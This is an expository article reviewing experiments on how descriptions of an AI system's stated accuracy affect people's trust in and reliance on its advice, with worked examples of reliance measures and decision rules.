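# How descriptions of an AI system's accuracy shape reliance on its advice, and why experiments use neutral descriptions

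## Trust, reliance and how they are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Lenders, hospitals and public employment services use this arrangement. It works well if the person follows the good recommendations and rejects the bad ones. People often can't check a recommendation directly, so their decision depends heavily on what they believe about the system, which comes partly from how it was described to them. Researchers have studied such beliefs since at least the 1970s, first about automated control systems and later about machine learning.

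In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to accept or reject ten loan applications. For each one, participants first decided on their own, using details such as the applicant's income, credit history and the amount requested. They then saw the same application with the AI's recommendation and could keep or change their answer. They earned £0.10 for every correct decision. The task was hard enough that twenty people in a pilot study, working without advice, got only 43% right on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants therefore had good reason to want help, and a little money to lose if the help was bad.

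### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is observable behaviour, namely whether the person acts on the recommendation. Lee and See link the two through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A description of the system acts on beliefs, at the start of the chain, and many other things can affect the steps between beliefs and reliance.

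An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not do so because there is too little time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, point out that overconfident people may dismiss correct recommendations and underconfident people may accept wrong ones, and neither mistake requires a particular opinion of the AI. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser we don't trust but whose advice we follow because it still looks like the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*,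 call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

Trust and reliance are related, but only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on the AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was .425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Either can also change without the other. He et al. explained their system's accuracy to some people with an analogy, such as the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast. Where the analogy worked, reported trust rose somewhat, but reliance did not improve. Schemmer et al. found roughly the reverse when they highlighted the words behind an AI's verdict on a text. People followed correct advice more often, while average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

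So a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for counting how often people follow the advice. The literature does not use "trust" and "reliance" consistently. For instance, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) use "trust" both for how often people revised their predictions to match the model's and for what people reported feeling. A headline about trust in AI may refer to either.

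### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. They give industrial examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

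Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, even if that level of trust suits one of the two systems. Including a percentage in a description can therefore only help people whose trust responds to it.

Calibration is about a system as a whole, but reliance can be judged for each decision. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong.

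That standard is demanding and sometimes impossible to meet. If the AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy, as Schemmer and colleagues note, is to follow the AI every time if it does better on average than the person, and never if it does worse. Judging case by case helps only when a person can detect some of the errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

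### The two-stage task

To tell whether advice changed someone's answer, an experimenter has to know their answer before the advice. This is why participants in the loan experiment gave their own answer, saw the advice, and then gave a final answer. Psychologists took this procedure from research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this kind of task. Four used a concurrent task, in which the advice appears together with the case, and some papers used both.

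Schoeffer and colleagues object to the two-stage task because in many workplaces nobody forms an independent judgement before the AI gives its advice, and because people who have committed themselves to an answer may stay anchored to it. If the anchoring is strong, two-stage experiments will understate how readily people go along with an AI in ordinary use. But the two-stage task lets the experimenter distinguish a person whom the AI persuaded from one who already agreed with it, which the concurrent task does not.

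### Four measures, on ten decisions

He and colleagues compute four measures of reliance from the two-stage task, among others:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions.
- Switch fraction = decisions where the person changed to the AI's answer ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with the AI.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = decisions where the person dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one ÷ decisions where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
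- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = decisions where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ decisions where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Here is an invented set of ten loan decisions to try them on.

| Application | Correct answer | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
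| 3 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 4 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5 | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 6 | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| 7 | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| 8 | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| 9 | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| 10 | accept | accept | reject | reject |

The AI is right on seven of the ten applications, and the person's first answers are right on six. The final answer matches the advice on all applications except 8 and 9, so the agreement fraction is 8/10, or 80%. The person initially disagrees with the AI on applications 6 to 10 and switches to its answer on 6, 7 and 10, so the switch fraction is 3/5, or 60%. On applications 6, 7 and 8, the person is initially wrong and the AI is right. The person switches on two of these, so RAIR is 2/3, or 67%. On applications 9 and 10, the person is initially right and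 the AI is wrong. The person keeps the correct answer on one of these, so RSR is 1/2, or 50%. Final accuracy is 7/10, the same as the AI's accuracy alone.

A second person with the same first answers switches on 6, 7 and 8 but not on 9 and 10. The agreement fraction is still 80% and the switch fraction still 60%, but RAIR and RSR are both 100% and nine final answers are right. A third person switches on 6, 9 and 10. The agreement and switch fractions are again 80% and 60%, but RAIR falls to 33%, RSR falls to zero, and only five final answers are right. Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on the AI, but not whether they rely on it at the right times. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of these measures.

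Researchers classify application 5 differently. The person ends up agreeing with wrong advice, which many researchers would count as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues, who devised RAIR and RSR, exclude such cases because the AI merely confirmed a mistake the person had already made. Of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted these cases as over-reliance, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two used another scheme, so rates of over-reliance from different papers are not always comparable.

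RAIR and RSR also need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues had 100 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice but no explanations. RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%, which means that people switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and about 28% of the time when it was wrong. This suggests that they were reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was right, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Accuracy fell slightly after people saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

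### Why following advice at the rate of its accuracy is not enough

A person can follow an AI's advice exactly as often as the AI is right and still follow it in the wrong cases. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) make this point in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using the example of someone who learns that an AI is right two times in three and therefore follows it two times in three. In their pilot study, the AI was right on 8 of 12 loan applications. Someone who followed it on 8 of the 12 could have accepted all 4 wrong recommendations and rejected 4 of the right ones.

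A person receives 12 recommendations, 8 right and 4 wrong, and follows 8 of them. Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. If the person rejects the 4 wrong recommendations, they score 12 out of 12. If they reject 4 of the right ones instead, they score 4 out of 12. The same rate of following can therefore produce scores from 33% to 100%.

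In general, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of recommendations that the person rejects, and *x* the share of all recommendations that are wrong and that the person rejects. By following everything the person would score *a*. Each wrong recommendation they reject gains them one right answer, and each right recommendation they reject (a share of *r* − *x*) costs them one. So:

final accuracy = *a* + *x* − (*r* − *x*) = *a* − *r* + 2*x*

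The person can't reject more wrong recommendations than there are, or more than they reject in total, so *x* is at most the smaller of 1 − *a* and *r*. The minimum of *x* is zero, unless the person rejects more recommendations than the AI gets right, in which case it is *r* − *a*. With *a* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/3, *x* ranges from 0 to 1/3 and final accuracy from 1/3 to 1. For someone who follows 90% of the same advice, final accuracy ranges only from 56.7% to 76.7%. In the ten invented decisions, *a* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.2, so final accuracy can range from 50% to 90%, and the third and second person are at the two ends of that range.

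A person who can't tell good advice from bad rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so *x* = *r*(1 − *a*), which is 1/9 here, and they can expect to score 5/9, or 55.6%. Following every recommendation would have given them 66.7%, so they lose eleven percentage points by matching the rate of following to the stated accuracy without knowing which recommendations to doubt. The more accurate the AI, the less of its advice a person can reject without scoring below it. Schoeffer and colleagues, who prove these bounds in general, show that anyone who follows less than 80% of the advice of a 90% accurate system is certain to do worse than the system alone.

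If an AI is right more than half the time and people can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice, anything that makes them follow more of it, including a flattering description of the AI, will raise their expected accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. This gain calls for caution, because the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Experiments on descriptions therefore need to examine right and wrong advice separately to see whether people have become more discerning.

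### What a system description contains

A system description is whatever people hear about a system from somebody else, before or alongside its advice, as opposed to what they find out by watching it work. It can be a single line. In the loan experiment some people read only that the system chose to accept or reject the application, and others also read that its accuracy was 75%. A longer description may have several parts:

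- the purpose, meaning what the system is for and what it gives advice about;
- the accuracy, as a percentage or in words;
- the origin, such as who built the system, with what method and from what data;
- warnings that it makes mistakes, or that people should check its advice;
- the label, for example "AI", "algorithm" or "expert system".

A neutral description gives the purpose, and perhaps a label, and leaves out how well the system performs.

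Lee and See divide the information that trust rests on into performance (what the system achieves), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They add that people infer one kind from another, guessing how a system works from its designers' intent and how well it performs from how it works. A description that doesn't mention accuracy can therefore still affect how accurate people think the system is. Technical details also don't necessarily make people more careful. In the experiments of *Misplaced Trust* (2020), telling people about a system's training data, architecture or performance made them follow its recommendations more often, whether or not those recommendations were correct.

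An accuracy figure always applies to a particular set of cases. Stated accuracy, the share of correct answers that people are told a system achieves, can therefore differ from observed accuracy, the share they see it achieve. Schemmer and colleagues gave their participants a general idea of the AI but no performance figures. Their classifier had an accuracy of 86%, but they picked the 16 reviews for the experiment so that it was right on exactly half of them. Announcing the 86% would have greatly overstated the accuracy of the advice that participants were about to get.

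## How a stated accuracy figure changes reliance

Before accepting advice from a system described as 90% accurate, a person has to believe the figure, decide whether it applies to the case in front of them, and compare it with how sure they are of their own answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates forming a belief about the AI's chance of being right from deciding whether to follow it, because people can go wrong at either step. A better description of accuracy can correct a wrong belief about the AI, but it won't help someone who believes the figure and is too sure of their own answer.

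### What the figure warrants

Take a question with two possible answers on which the person and the AI disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *q* the person's confidence in their own answer. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is:

*a*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*]

This is more than one half whenever *a* is greater than *q*. So the person should switch to the AI's answer if the AI's accuracy exceeds their confidence in their own answer, and otherwise keep their own. The table gives the chance that the AI is right for four stated accuracies.

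| Confidence in own answer | AI 60% accurate | AI 70% accurate | AI 90% accurate | AI 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 61% | 86% | 93% |
| 70% | 39% | 50% | 79% | 89% |
| 80% | 27% | 37% | 69% | 83% |
| 90% | 14% | 21% | 50% | 68% |

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, but it can still help people decide when to switch to the system's answer, because they can use it to work out how unsure they need to be before switching. The calculation assumes that the person's mistakes and the system's are independent. If the same cases are hard for both, a system that is 90% accurate overall will be less accurate on the cases where the person hesitates, and the figure then justifies less switching than the table suggests.

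Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) also compared people's choices with those of a rational decision-maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. They found that people used AI systems less effectively when they lacked information about the systems' quality, and that disclosing even some of this information could improve decisions.

### The speed-dating experiment

Yin and colleagues tested how people respond to a stated accuracy figure. In their first experiment, 1,994 workers on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk read descriptions of forty real speed dates. Each description gave the age and background of a participant and their date, what the participant valued in a partner, and how the participant rated their date. The workers predicted whether the participant would want to see their date again, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and could then revise their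 own.

Some people read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that the researchers had evaluated it on a large set of speed daters and found it to be 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate. They saw the figure again with every prediction.

Participants were randomly assigned to read one version of the description, and everyone saw the same forty dates with the same forty predictions. The model was right on 80% of them, whatever the description said. Participants got no feedback on their own or the model's accuracy until they had finished the first twenty dates, so until then they had no track record to compare with the stated figure. If people who read 95% followed the model more often than people who read 60%, only the stated figure could explain the difference, because both groups got the same advice.

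To do this without lying, the researchers built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a separate set of 500 speed daters, and used forty dates on which all four made the same predictions. Each figure was therefore true of its model but a poor guide to the accuracy of the advice people were about to get.

In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) had 146 people judge whether tweets were offensive, with help from a simulated AI whose displayed accuracy was 60% or 90%. The AI's actual accuracy changed along with the displayed figure, so any difference in behaviour could come from the figure, the better advice, or both.

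### Results before feedback

Stated accuracy changed how often people followed the model. It accounted for 3.6% of the variation between people in the agreement fraction, 6.1% in the switch fraction, and 4.9% in the trust they reported afterwards (measured by eta squared). Differences of this size would almost never arise by chance in a sample this large.

The stated accuracy figure explained about six per cent of the variation in switching (an effect size of 0.061). That share is small mostly because people who read the same description differ so much from one another. If the whole effect were a gap between people who read a high figure and everybody else, the two groups would be about half a standard deviation apart. That is a substantial change for one sentence and its reminders, but the figure would still be a poor predictor of what any particular person will do.

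Yin and colleagues tested five descriptions of an AI system's accuracy, which fell into two clusters by their effect on reliance. One cluster contained the descriptions with no figure, 60% and 70%, and the other contained those with 90% and 95%. The study also varied payment, which made ten groups, and compared every pair of groups on both agreement and switching. Of the 48 comparisons between clusters, 37 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 2 of the 42 within clusters.

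People may well treat accuracy figures as only "high" or "not high", but people who understood the figures perfectly would show a similar pattern if they switched whenever the model was more likely to be right than they were. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer should keep it if the model is 60% or 70% accurate and switch if it is 90% or 95% accurate. If people's confidence mostly lies between 70% and 90%, the difference between 60% and 70%, or between 90% and 95%, hardly matters to their decisions. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need to measure people's confidence in each answer before they saw the model's.

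People who read no accuracy figure followed the model about as often as people who read 60% or 70%. Stating 90% raised reliance compared with giving no figure, but stating 60% did not measurably reduce it. This doesn't show that people who read no figure thought the model was 60% or 70% accurate, because the experiment measured how often they followed the model and how much they trusted it, not what accuracy they assumed, and because they didn't see the reminders that everyone else saw.

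Everyone received $1.50, and some people earned another $0.10 for each correct final prediction, up to $4 in all. The bonus had no measurable effect on how often people followed the model or on how much the stated accuracy influenced them. This counts against the idea that people relied on the stated accuracy only because they had no incentive to think. But the sums were small, and Yin and colleagues warn against extending the result to doctors making life-or-death decisions.

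The effect reappeared in the second experiment, in which 757 new people read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. The model was actually right on 55% of the dates for some people and on 100% for others. In both groups, people who read 90% followed the model more during the first half, before they received feedback on its record. Such feedback had weakened the effect in the first experiment.

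People who read that the model was 95% accurate relied on it more, although its actual accuracy was 80%. The agreement and switch fractions include both right and wrong advice, so these results don't show that people became better at spotting the model's mistakes.

### When a figure adds little

A stated accuracy figure can also leave reliance almost unchanged. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could revise their answer. About half received no information about the AI. The others read that it was right about 76% of the time, did better than most humans but worse than the very best, and used algorithms developed by a leading research team. With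 every recommendation, they also saw how often the AI was right about people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%).

The two groups revised their answers similarly and ended up about equally accurate. At the end, people who had read the description estimated on average that the AI had been right 68.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% among those who hadn't.

Those averages suggest why the description had so little effect. People who read no description already estimated the AI's accuracy to within ten points of the true figure, so reading 76% gave them little new information. The speed-dating results fit this, since a stated 70% also made no measurable difference compared with stating no figure. A figure should matter most when it is far from what people would otherwise assume, as 90% and 95% may have been.

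The more detailed figures were also hard to use. They gave the share of over-21s whom the AI labelled "Over 21", but a person looking at a recommendation needs the reverse, namely the share of "Over 21" recommendations that are right. Half of the people in the photographs were over 21, so the conversion is:

- "Over 21" is right in 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.30) = 73% of cases.
- "Under 21" is right in 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.17) = 80% of cases.

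"Under 21" was therefore the safer recommendation, although 70% looks worse than 83%. People who had seen the figures 160 times still thought "Over 21" recommendations were more accurate, estimating their accuracy at 70.9%, compared with 62.2% for "Under 21" recommendations. The figures clearly didn't correct this mistake, but confusing the two kinds of percentage can't be the whole explanation for it, because people who saw no figures made it too (65.1% and 58.3%). Nobody told participants that the photographs were split evenly, so they also lacked a number needed for the conversion.

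People also revised their answers too little when they were unsure and too much when the AI contradicted a firm opinion. If someone thinks there is a 45% chance that a person is over 21, an "Over 21" recommendation from this AI should raise that to about 69%, but people in this range moved by about 8 points rather than 24. If someone puts the chance at only 2.5%, the same recommendation should raise it to about 7%, but people who started near there ended at 32% on average. These large revisions are more sensible than they look, because people's first answers were right only 61.8% of the time, so many of the firm opinions must have been too firm. Kovach and colleagues found this pattern with and without the description.

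### Discounting high percentages

In the speed-dating experiment, participants left much of the model's advice unused even when they were told its accuracy was high. Every group's average switch fraction was between 20% and 60% in the first half. By the rule above, people who believed the stated accuracy of 95% should have kept their own answer only when they were more than 95% sure of it. They had little reason to be that sure, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants matched or exceeded the model's actual accuracy of 80% in that half.

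Some people may simply not have believed the figure. Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) offer another explanation, which is that people take in the figure but give a high probability less weight than it deserves. The idea comes from prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that theory a person deciding under risk acts on a weight *w*(*p*) rather than on the probability *p* itself. A common form of the weighting function is:

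*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

The curvature γ (gamma) describes how strongly people distort probabilities. If γ is 1, they weight each probability at its actual value. If it is somewhat below 1, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

Researchers can't observe these weights, so they infer them from certainty equivalents, the sure sums that people find as attractive as particular gambles. Suppose an investment pays $100 with a probability of 90% and otherwise nothing, and someone finds it as attractive as $81 for certain. If they value money in proportion to its amount, they are giving the 90% a weight of 0.81. Researchers can collect answers for many probabilities and look for the γ that fits them best.

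Kamada and colleagues arrived at a γ of 0.751. For a stated accuracy of 90%, the calculation runs as follows:

1. 0.9^0.751 = 0.924 and 0.1^0.751 = 0.177, which add up to 1.101.
2. 1.101^(1/0.751) = 1.137.
3. The weight of 90% is 0.924 ÷ 1.137 = 0.81, and the weight of 10% is 0.177 ÷ 1.137 = 0.16.

A person with this curvature treats a 90% accurate system roughly as if it were 81% accurate, and a 10% chance of error as if it were 16%. Someone who is 85% sure of their own answer would then keep it, although they should switch based on the stated 90% accuracy.

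The evidence for this value is thin, since it comes from 20 students who considered hypothetical investments. The weights also come from gambles, using certainty-equivalent questions in which one option is a sure thing. A person deciding whether to take an AI's advice has no safe option, because both their own answer and the AI's could be wrong.

Even if the value is right, the weighting function can't explain a weak response to the difference between 60% and 95% accuracy. By the same formula, stated accuracies of 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% have weights of 0.54, 0.62, 0.81 and 0.88. The function makes all four systems look worse, but the lowest and highest are still 34 points apart, compared with 35 as stated.

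People also have some sense of how likely their own answer is to be right, and they may distort that probability too. If they distort both probabilities in the same way, the larger one stays larger and their choice doesn't change. Probability weighting therefore reduces switching only if people discount the system's percentage more than their own feeling of certainty.

### Overrating one's own judgement

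The rival explanation is that people read the figure more or less correctly but think too highly of their own answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tried to measure both errors in the same people, using advice from a language model. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged whether thirty factual statements were true, and could look things up. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 90% of the statements marked 90% really were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding.

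Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone (73.3%). But when the AI was confident, giving a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, participants would have scored higher by following it. They were also far too sure of their own answers. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

In a second stage, new participants saw the AI's probability for some statements, while for others they knew only the overall share of true statements. The researchers compared each participant's answers under these conditions to estimate how much weight participants gave their own information and the AI's. Correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI.

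A simpler model of the same data makes the difference easier to see. It takes the log odds of each source, meaning the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and multiplies them by a weight. A weight of 1 is correct if the two sources are independent. The participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, the weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for themselves. Suppose that an AI is 90% sure a statement is false, that the person's own information makes it 80% likely to be true, and that true and false statements are equally common:

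| Decision-maker | Treats the AI's 90% as | Treats their own 80% as | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 90% | 80% | Follow the AI |
| Online participants | 85% | 90% | Keep own answer |
| Radiologists | 64% | 77% | Keep own answer |

The online participants and the radiologists both rely too little on the AI, but for different reasons. The participants discount the AI only slightly, and they would follow it if they didn't overrate their own information. The radiologists, if anything, underrate their own readings, but they discount the AI so heavily that they still rely on it too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust outside advice but misjudge their own abilities. This is a hypothesis, since the two studies also used different tasks and different AI systems.

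On this evidence, overconfidence better explains the low switching in the speed-dating experiment, whose participants were also amateurs working online. A weight of 0.81 for a stated 90% is close to the 85% in the table, so amateurs discount a high figure by roughly the same amount in both accounts. The accounts differ on whether that discount keeps people from switching, and on this question Agarwal and colleagues have far more participants, real payments and the right kind of decision. The discount may matter much more for experts.

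People also lose more accuracy by under-using the AI's probabilities when the AI is better. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues combined the human responses from their experiment with predictions by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. They predicted that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would classify 83.0% correctly.

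Unlike the figure in a system description, these probabilities change with every statement, so people can see which advice to doubt. *When Should I Trust This?*, a 2026 experiment with chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, also attached its confidence labels and percentages to single answers. People may treat such a number differently from one figure for the whole system. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) examined both kinds in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. The model's confidence in each prediction accounted for 11.1% of the variation in people's beliefs, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they agreed with the model or switched to its answer. Its overall stated accuracy accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in beliefs, but it did affect behaviour, accounting for 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 0.8% in switching.

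## What people assume when nothing is said about accuracy

People who are told nothing about an AI's accuracy judge its advice using their prior expectation, which is what they already believe about how accurate such a system is. The speed-dating experiment did not measure this expectation. Later experiments used other tasks to compare giving people no accuracy information with giving them a figure, and in some, participants reported the accuracy they expected.

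### No figure against 75%

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, 87 people saw only the system's recommendation, 92 also read that it was 75% accurate, and 102 read the accuracy figure with an analogy. No measure of reliance differed significantly between the groups, nor did average trust. Final decisions were right 54% of the time without the accuracy figure, 55% with the figure alone, and 48% with the figure and an analogy, perhaps because a comparison with weather forecasts or late trains reminded people that the system could fail. The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate difference in reliance, but it could easily have missed a small one.

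People in all three groups left much of the good advice unused. He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans, though they didn't ask participants how confident they were. Overconfidence could explain why the figure made no difference, if most people felt more than 75% sure of their own answers whatever they read. But the figure would also have made no difference if people already assumed that the system was right about three times in four, and the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

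It is also unclear how good the advice was. He and colleagues say the system was right on six of the ten applications when they describe how they chose them, but they report seven in their results. They also report that, on every application, some participants erred by following wrong advice and others by rejecting right advice. With only two possible answers, this can happen only if different participants received different recommendations for the same application. The groups can still be compared if all three got equally good advice. But anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 60% or 70%, so the stated 75% was somewhat too high.

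A follow-up by He and colleagues tested 248 new people with a system that was right on exactly three of every four applications. Each participant read the 75% figure with three different analogies in turn. They relied on the system about equally with each analogy, although they knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains. Every participant was given the figure, so the follow-up can't tell us what people assume when nothing is said about accuracy.

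### When the AI is worse than people expect

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured both what people expected and what they did. Each of 545 online participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or submit the AI's.

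The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, which identified the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers grouped transcripts into sets of five in which the AI was right once, twice or three times, so its accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch. Unlike the figures in the speed-dating experiment, this accuracy described exactly the advice they were about to get. The other half read only a neutral description, which said that "an artificial intelligence (AI) system" had made guesses for the same transcripts.

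Bhattacharya and colleagues start from the rule that people switch to the AI's answer if its accuracy exceeds their confidence in their own. When no accuracy figure is given, people have to use the accuracy they expect. A disclosed figure that they believe therefore changes their decision only when their confidence lies between the expected and the actual accuracy. Someone who expects 60% accuracy and is 50% sure of their own answer will switch if told nothing, but will keep their answer if told that the AI is 20% accurate. Being told 60% changes nothing, because they already assumed it.

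The results fit this rule well:

| AI's accuracy | Switched, no figure | Switched, figure disclosed | Change in accuracy, no figure | Change in accuracy, figure disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those where the person and the AI already agreed, so they are lower than a switch fraction would be. The changes compare people's final answers with their first guesses. Of these changes, the five-point loss and the two ten-point gains were statistically significant.

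Without an accuracy figure, people switched about equally often whether the AI was right once or three times in five. They couldn't see which guesses were right, so they had to rely mostly on their expectations. At the end, their median estimate for each of the three AIs was that three of the five guesses, or 60%, were correct. That was close to the truth for the best AI and three times the true number for the worst. People with higher expectations also switched more often, even after the researchers controlled for confidence and the difficulty of the transcripts.

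People asked at the end may adjust their stated belief to fit what they have just done. So Bhattacharya and colleagues asked further groups of 30 people before showing them any advice, and offered $1.50 for a correct estimate. The answer was again about three in five. But asking first changed how people used the 20% accurate AI, so measuring the prior expectation this way may disturb the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The 60% figure is also rough, because people could only answer with a whole number from zero to five, and someone with no opinion might well pick three.

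Even people who knew that the AI was 20% accurate, which is worse than guessing, submitted its answer for 14% of the transcripts. This could have been reasonable, because they knew that one of the AI's five guesses was right. The 14% equals an average of 0.7 switches per person, about what one would expect if many people tried to pick out the correct guess.

This experiment also offers some support for the explanation that He and colleagues could only infer. In the groups with the 60% accurate AI, people were on average about 60% confident in their own guesses, but only 37% of those guesses were right.

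The rule also fits the loan, dating and face-judging experiments, where stating an accuracy between 60% and 76% made little or no difference compared with stating none. These results are not enough to infer a precise default, because different combinations of expectation and confidence can produce the same behaviour.

Expectations about accuracy may affect whether people seek advice at all. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and others (2024) in which people could request the verdict of a lie-detection algorithm, for free or for a small fee. Participants didn't know that the algorithm was 67% accurate. Only a minority asked for the verdict, though those who did nearly always followed it. Whether people asked depended partly on how well they thought the algorithm would do compared with themselves. In the usual experiment everyone sees the advice, so this effect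 of leaving accuracy unstated doesn't show up.

### When disclosure raises trust

If people expect too much, an honest figure should lower their trust. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, found the opposite. They had 70 people, mostly students, look for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An automated system helped by drawing a box around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant worked with two settings of the system:

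| Setting | False alarms (50 images without a mine) | Misses (50 images with a mine) | Share of boxes that marked a real mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 (12%) | 11 (22%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 (24%) | 5 (10%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |

Both settings gave the right answer on 83 of 100 images. Only one group learned the false-alarm rate before each block of images, and that group trusted the system more at both settings. The script gave the rate as 12% or 24% "of the trials", but those were the percentages for images without a mine. Taken literally, they were twice the actual rates across all images.

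However, the researchers told everyone, including the uninformed group, that the system was not entirely perfect and that its false-alarm rate could change, and showed them an example of each kind of error. People who know that a system raises false alarms, but not how many, may imagine a rate worse than 24%, in which case the figure would reassure them. Knocton and colleagues didn't ask what participants expected, so this is a guess. They suggest instead that information about how a system operates raises trust by itself. The result was only just statistically significant (p = .040) and needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

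People's use of the advice is easier to interpret. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the system raised more alarms, while the informed group's readiness hardly changed. Mines were equally common in both blocks, so the uninformed group was being influenced by how often the system raised alarms. Yet disclosure didn't measurably improve anyone's ability to tell mines from rocks. Participants had little to gain from the system in any case, since those with some practice were right 84% of the time without it and 81% or 82% with it.

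### Where expectations come from

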